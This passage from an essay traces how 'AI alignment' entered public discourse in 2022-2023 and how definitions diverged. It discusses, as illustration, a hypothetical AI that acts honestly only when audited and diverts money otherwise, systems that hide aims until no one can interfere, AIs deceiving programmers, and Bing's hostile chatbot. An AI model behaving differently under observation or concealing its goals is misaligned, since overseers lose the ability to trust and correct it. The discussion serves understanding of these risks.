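4. Engineers usually learn from failures, but here the first serious failure would kill the people who needed to learn from it.

He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by an airstrike on a "rogue datacenter".

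The argument depends heavily on its fourth step. If weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, developers can practise on the weaker ones, and Bing would be a lesson that did little harm. Yudkowsky expected the important failures to appear only once an AI was too capable to correct, and he doubted that anyone would see in advance that a system was about to become that capable. The essay gives little argument for this, and his near-certainty was far above the 10% that had alarmed Klein.

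Yudkowsky mentioned "AI alignment" twice without defining it. He complained that progress on it lagged far behind progress in AI capabilities, and that OpenAI's plan was "to make some future AI do our AI alignment homework". Readers could infer that alignment meant getting an AI to do what people want and to care about them, because he wrote at length about AI that would do neither. But his prediction got more attention than the term. The next day, a Fox News reporter read it out at a White House press briefing and asked the press secretary about it.

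Newspapers introduced a few readers to the specialists' vocabulary. In *Time for a timeout on ‘horrors’ of A(lien) I(ntelligence)*, published in the New York Post on 1 April 2023, a philosopher recommended Christian's book as an overview and recalled that *Superintelligence* had described AI alignment as "philosophy with a deadline". In that book, Bostrom called the technical task "the control problem". By 2023 the newer term had become natural enough for a writer to apply it to a book from 2014.

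### The extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed it, according to *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Morozov, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

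The sentence does not mention "alignment" or explain how AI might cause extinction. This probably helped it attract signatures. People who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign alongside people who feared an AI with goals of its own, while a sentence about alignment would have described only the second fear.

It did not bring the two camps in Mitchell's culture war together. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that summer, Klein said the camps disagreed about what kind of thing AI was. In his understanding, the critics who worked on bias and disinformation saw talk of extinction as part of a "ridiculous hype system" that sent money to a few companies and distracted people from existing harms. He also thought asking for a pause because AI might kill everyone was not "a winning position" in politics. He would have required companies to meet a standard before releasing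 a product, such as explaining how their systems reach their answers.

OpenAI used the specialists' term in its public announcements. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". In July the company announced a team to build an "automated alignment researcher", which was close to the plan that Yudkowsky had mocked. Fortune's report by Hagy (2023) described this as a superintelligence designed to control superintelligence, but OpenAI's announcement had described a system of roughly human ability that could do alignment research. The difference matters because a company that already had a trustworthy superintelligence would have solved most of the problem.

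Governments took up the word "alignment" in the Bletchley Declaration, dated 1 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. It warns of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is close to Christiano's intent alignment, though the declaration does not specify whose intent counts. The governments acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction.

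### Whether the fear spread further than the term

| Text | Date | "Alignment" or "aligned" | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta Magazine (Mitchell) | 13 December 2022 | Yes, explained | Extinction, as others' view |
| Roose | 16 February 2023 | No | Manipulation of users |
| TIME on Bing | February 2023 | Yes, explained | Loss of control |
| Klein | 26 February 2023 | Yes, explained | Companies' business models |
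| Klein | 12 March 2023 | Only in an organisation's name | Extinction or loss of control |
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | Once, unexplained | Loss of control, lost jobs, propaganda |
| Yudkowsky | 29 March 2023 | Twice, unexplained | Extinction |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | No | Extinction |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Once, briefly glossed | Catastrophic harm |

The two public statements publicised the danger of AI more than the term "alignment". People mostly learned what the term meant from columns and articles, especially those about Bing. The Bletchley Declaration is an exception because it uses the term without raising the fear of extinction. All of these are prominent texts, so the pattern might differ in ordinary news stories.

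Most of the public's fear of AI predated the extinction statement. In a YouGov poll of 3 April 2023, eight weeks before the statement appeared, 46% of US adults were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race. The pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay had been in the news for only a few days. They may have raised the figure, but films and novels had been describing murderous machines for decades. The poll measured concern, not whether people had heard of the alignment problem or could explain it.

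It is harder to measure how far the term spread. Google Trends gives a term's share of all searches on a scale where its peak is 100, so it doesn't show how many people searched. Searches for "alignment" also include those about car wheels and page layouts, while searches for "the alignment problem" include those for Christian's book. Article counts have similar faults. A search of newspaper archives would count Klein's March column because it names the Alignment Research Center, and might count his February column twice because Portside republished it. It would also include ordinary uses of the word, as when Klein's interviewer at 80,000 Hours wondered how to make companies' incentives "more aligned with society".

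Two less direct signs suggest that interest in AI grew faster than knowledge of this term. When Klein asked his podcast audience for questions in April 2023, the responses were "overwhelmingly focused on artificial intelligence", according to the New York Times' *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023). Cambridge Dictionary's editors chose "hallucinate", the term that Roose had explained in his Bing column, as their word of the year for 2023. Neither sign measures how familiar people were with "alignment", and a dictionary's choice is partly a matter of taste.

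## How public definitions of alignment differed from specialists' definitions

To define "alignment", a writer has to specify what must be aligned and with what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, use these two questions to sort the research literature, and the questions work just as well for the definitions that journalists, professors and officials gave the public. Some of these definitions concern what a system produces, such as a photo label or a chatbot's reply, while others concern the goals of future systems. A reader who had learned one kind of definition could easily misunderstand a writer who meant the other.

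### Glossaries, a lexicon and a word of the year

The plainest definition appeared in January 2022, before ChatGPT, when OpenAI announced progress on the problem. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) defined the term for Fortune's readers as the difficulty of making sure an AI system does what humans want. This definition covers both a chatbot that ignores instructions and a machine that destroys the world.

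Later glossaries were more specific, but they disagreed. TIME's *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence*, from 2023, presents the alignment problem as a long-term danger. It stresses that AI could not yet overpower its designers, but says that it might one day, and that current training methods might then produce systems that harm humanity, whether in pursuit of arbitrary goals or to gain power. A glossary from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, defines the problem as a discrepancy between the objectives people intend for a system and "the output it produces". Its example is Google Photos labelling Black people "gorillas", a kind of failure that TIME covered under "Bias".

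The example of Google's program mislabelling pictures doesn't fit the rest of The Conversation's entry very well. According to the entry, a misaligned system can perform impressively and still act against human values, but Google's program was performing badly. The boat that circled a lagoon for points would have been a better example.

It is unclear whether the New York Times defined "alignment" in its glossary of 27 March 2023. *Key Terms*, a web page that draws on that glossary and four other sources, explains "hallucination", "bias" and "emergent behavior" but not "alignment". The page may have left out an entry that was in the glossary.

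At the end of 2023, two of the seven scholars who chose words to sum up the year for the Harvard Gazette's *One way of putting it* picked "alignment", but they defined it differently. Isaac Kohane, who works on biomedical informatics, applied it to what language models say, describing it as the effort to stop them from producing nonsense, bias or talk of taking over the world. He compared this to teaching a very clever parrot not to embarrass its owner in front of a grandmother. The psychologist Steven Pinker defined it as a concern about whether AI systems have the same goals as humans. He traced the concern to a fear that future systems will be agents with goals of their own, and gave the example of an AI that eliminates cancer by exterminating people.

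Pinker also told readers that "alignment" had a milder sense, as a synonym for AI safety that covers bias and deepfakes. In *Alignment is one of six words of the year*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter praised his "lucid definition" but doubted his claim that AI safety had led OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gives the oddest definition. Its lexicon, still online in August 2026, defines the alignment problem as a situation in which an AI's responses do not match "human moral or aesthetic preferences", and cites Christian's book but gives his name as "Brian Christiansen". This definition would include an ugly picture but exclude the boat race, one of the book's best examples, because circling a lagoon isn't morally or aesthetically objectionable. The lexicon's separate entry for "alignment" is more sensible and refers to human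 preferences or values in general.

Two later definitions show that the split has lasted. *What is AI alignment?* (Jonker and Gomstyn, 2024), written for IBM's customers, defines alignment as the process of encoding human values and goals into models to make them helpful, safe and reliable. *What is AI Alignment?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a system's goals as well as its behaviour.

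| Source | Date | What must be aligned | With what | Harm named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | January 2022 | What a system does | What humans want | None in the definition |
| TIME | 2023 | Future AI able to overpower its designers | Human values | Harm to humanity |
| The Conversation | Undated, after ChatGPT | Output | Intended objectives | A racist photo label |
| Harvard Gazette (Kohane) | Late 2023 | Language models' output | Human values, expectations and social norms | Nonsense, bias, threatening talk |
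| Harvard Gazette (Pinker) | Late 2023 | Systems' goals | Human goals | Extermination; in the milder sense, bias and deepfakes |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Online in August 2026 | Responses | Moral or aesthetic preferences | None beyond the mismatch |
| Jonker and Gomstyn | October 2024 | Models | Human values and goals | Biased, harmful or inaccurate output |
| Stanford HAI | Online in 2026 | Goals and behaviour | People's values, rules and intentions | Deception, unsafe shortcuts, pursuit of the wrong metric |

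None of these definitions explains the distinction between trying and succeeding, which is central to Paul Christiano's definition. The assistant who mistakenly bought apples is aligned by Christiano's definition, but not by Kahn's or The Conversation's, because the person wanted oranges.

### Three failures judged by four definitions

Specialists' own definitions of alignment also lead to conflicting conclusions. The table shows how they apply to the Google Photos label, Bing's hostile chatbot, and a hypothetical system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

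| Failure | Intent alignment | Value alignment | Alignment as a field | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled photograph | Not misaligned | Misaligned, if effects count | Mostly outside it | Failure, by analogy |
| Hostile chatbot | Unclear | Misaligned | Possible warning sign | Failure |
| Good behaviour only in tests | Misaligned, if it hides another aim | Misaligned, if the hidden aim is bad | Central problem | Apparent success |

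In May 2023, Wikipedia's article *AI alignment* described a misaligned system as one that is competent at advancing some objectives, "but not the intended ones". Google Photos gave certain pictures a degrading label because it was bad at labelling them, which Jha and colleagues would call a harm from incompetence rather than from misdirected competence. A person who judges value alignment by a system's effects would still call Google Photos misaligned. The term "alignment training" applies to language models, but a product team would treat the label in much the same way, as unwanted output to train away.

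The chatbot is harder to judge by intent alignment because it is unclear whether it was trying to do anything. If it was drawing on stories about sinister machines, as Klein suggested, its threats are weak evidence of its aims. The other senses of alignment can be applied without knowing whether it had any. A search assistant that calls a user a threat violates ordinary standards of decency, and alignment training is supposed to prevent that kind of reply.

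The third case is a hypothetical bookkeeping program that keeps honest accounts when it detects an auditor and diverts money when it does not. Its skill makes it more dangerous. Jha and colleagues explain that researchers who fear a takeover worry about such systems because an AI whose objectives people would reject has an incentive to hide them until nobody can interfere. Yet a company that judged alignment by test output would rate the program as fully aligned, and further training on the same tests might teach it to hide its intentions better.

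A system that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere is not necessarily concealing anything. The maze program that learned to seek green things would pass every test that had a green exit sign. Other systems may make mistakes in situations their training did not cover.

Intent alignment and alignment training therefore classify the photograph and the bookkeeper in opposite ways. The Conversation's definition compares objectives with output, so the bookkeeper would pass as aligned during an audit, as under alignment training. TIME's glossary lists similar cases under several entries: facial recognition that works worse for Black people under "Bias", Bing's hostility under "Competitive Pressure", and AIs that deceive their programmers to seem less dangerous under "Explainability".

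### Krueger on false reassurance

David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, explains the divergence through the history of language models in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026). Specialists had used "alignment" for the problem of building an AI that people could safely trust to act for them. GPT-3 later could translate a list of fruit into French if a user began the list, but it did not reliably follow instructions. It had the ability to do such tasks, but developers had to train it further to make it act as though it wanted to help. Many researchers began to call this work "alignment", although getting a model to do what people want is different from getting it to want to do it.

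The change led some people to switch which term they identified with. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger quotes a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

Krueger argues that mixing different meanings of "alignment" makes AI look safer than it is. When a company calls its model "very aligned", it may mean only that the model seems to behave as intended, but a listener may assume that someone has verified the model's goals. Krueger calls this missing step, finding out whether the training worked, the assurance problem. He adds that alignment is a matter of degree and that nobody knows how much is enough. Even a perfectly aligned AI could do harm if it served an institution that cared about profit and not people.

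Krueger says that all the confusions he lists make the situation look better than it is, but his list consists mainly of ways to overstate success. His argument is convincing for claims of success. Claims of failure, however, can make the situation look worse than it is. Someone who learned the term "alignment" from TIME and then read that Bing was "misaligned" might conclude that a search engine was trying to overpower its makers.

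### Dai on products

Jessica Dai blamed commercial incentives in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. OpenAI used RLHF and Anthropic used Constitutional AI to train chatbots towards "helpfulness, harmlessness, and honesty". Dai compared such training to a focus group and thought it mainly solved the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". She argued that averaging people's views of what made a chatbot pleasant was easier than dealing with their disagreements about values, or finding values that would prevent a catastrophe.

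She also thought the training made a chatbot sound good without necessarily making it good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they produced "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and diligent. One request to each chatbot is weak evidence of a general fault, but the answers show the kind of stereotype that a ban on racial slurs would not prevent.

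Dai's concern for present harms led her to question the usual story of AI catastrophe, which assumes that people have already chosen to let algorithms make important decisions and control resources. She wanted more attention to that choice and to existing cases, such as criminal justice algorithms that might reduce the number of people in jail without reducing racial disparities.

Dai's account fits Kohane's definition well, because a polite parrot is roughly what the companies' alignment training was meant to produce. It explains TIME's and Pinker's definitions less well, since they concern dangers that chatbot customers were not paying to remove. Commercial value also doesn't show that a safety technique is useless, since good brakes help sell cars. Dai conceded that alignment methods might help with concrete harms, and she did not want researchers to stop. These objections don't refute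 her point about appearances, which, like Krueger's assurance problem, concerns the gap between a model that seems good and one that is.

### LaCroix and colleagues on double meanings

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coined the word "glosslighting" for a practice they see across AI research and marketing. A speaker uses a familiar word that suggests something impressive, and can retreat to a narrow technical definition if anyone objects. With "alignment", the public hears a promise of moral harmony between machines and people, while a developer may have only trained a model on people's preferences. LaCroix and colleagues do not accuse every speaker of intending to deceive. They argue that the term applies as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions benefit from it. They also note that programmers once called unintended behaviour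 a bug, not a mismatch with human values.

The more demanding sense of "alignment" came first, in MIRI's 2014 research agenda. Jha and colleagues likewise trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research on advanced AI around 2016, before others adopted it. Companies then took the specialists' word for a very hard task and applied it to an easier one. Either definition could mislead the public, though Kohane's definition suggests that some outsiders understood the narrower sense well.

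LaCroix and colleagues want researchers to choose plainer terms, but these are difficult to find. In *Don't call it AI alignment*, a forum poster from outside the field complains that the issue is really about control, but Christiano had dropped the name "control" because people objected to it.

LaCroix and colleagues cite a 2001 paper on ambiguity that celebrated double meanings, as in a joke that an origami society must have folded. One of its co-authors responded in *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse*, accepting that double meanings work differently when one side has more power and knowledge. A researcher can ask a colleague which sense of "alignment" she means, but a newspaper reader usually can't ask.

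### The case for a broad term

Specialists had no agreed definition of alignment for journalists to distort. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, written for its course on the subject, says there is "no strict consensus" about which term refers to which idea. Jha and colleagues found three competing ideals among researchers: a system that reliably does its task, a system that does not worsen social problems, and a system that does not pursue harmful goals in the world. Some papers also describe reducing hallucinations as alignment.

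A broad term can also bring together people whose work overlaps. Jha and colleagues accept, for example, that filtering a model's training data may help both people who worry about social harms and people who fear an AI takeover. Christian's book depended on this kind of overlap.

But the ideals sometimes conflict. A model that makes fewer factual errors will spread less misinformation, yet a better grasp of its own situation might help a misaligned system deceive its overseers. Nobody knows how often such conflicts occur, and Jha and colleagues propose measuring them. Their stronger example is auditing. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", the same phrase that governments used in the Bletchley Declaration, without distinguishing between the ideals. An auditor who checks whether a model can copy itself to other computers learns nothing about whether it treats women and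 men alike. Anyone who has to certify a system therefore needs a narrower term, though the broad one is good enough for introducing the subject.

### What surveys have measured

No published survey appears to have asked people what "AI alignment" means. In the closest survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine-learning experience how well they knew various terms. A third had never heard of "the AI alignment problem" or knew it only by name. Only about 10% of those invited took part. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, so some who claimed to know the term may have meant different things by it. Still, if a third of this group barely knew the term, most of the public probably knew it less well.

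Other researchers defined alignment themselves. Respondents to the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine may follow its instructions exactly and still defeat their purpose. 54% then called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of German and American opinion, defines alignment as acting on the intentions and values of developers or deployers. This definition omits the user, whom most of the public definitions would include.

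In experiments on "perceived alignment," people predict an AI's choices or judge whether it shares human values. They can do this without knowing the term "alignment," so the results don't show how they define it. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices and to predict what an AI would choose for a human user. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. For *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 601 people completed a questionnaire about scenarios that included a household robot and a harmful chatbot.

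People can also fear the problem without a name for it. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, 64% thought "systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways" was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. That is close to what Pinker meant by alignment, though respondents chose from a list and might not have raised the danger themselves. When pollsters for *UK Compass* asked British adults in December 2025 to describe AI in their own words, they mentioned brains, machines, monsters and fakes.

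Published definitions are therefore only indirect evidence of public understanding, because people may not have read them or taken them in. The best comparison is "hallucination", the other technical term that reached the public in 2023. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 21% of survey respondents asked about AI hallucinations took the term literally.
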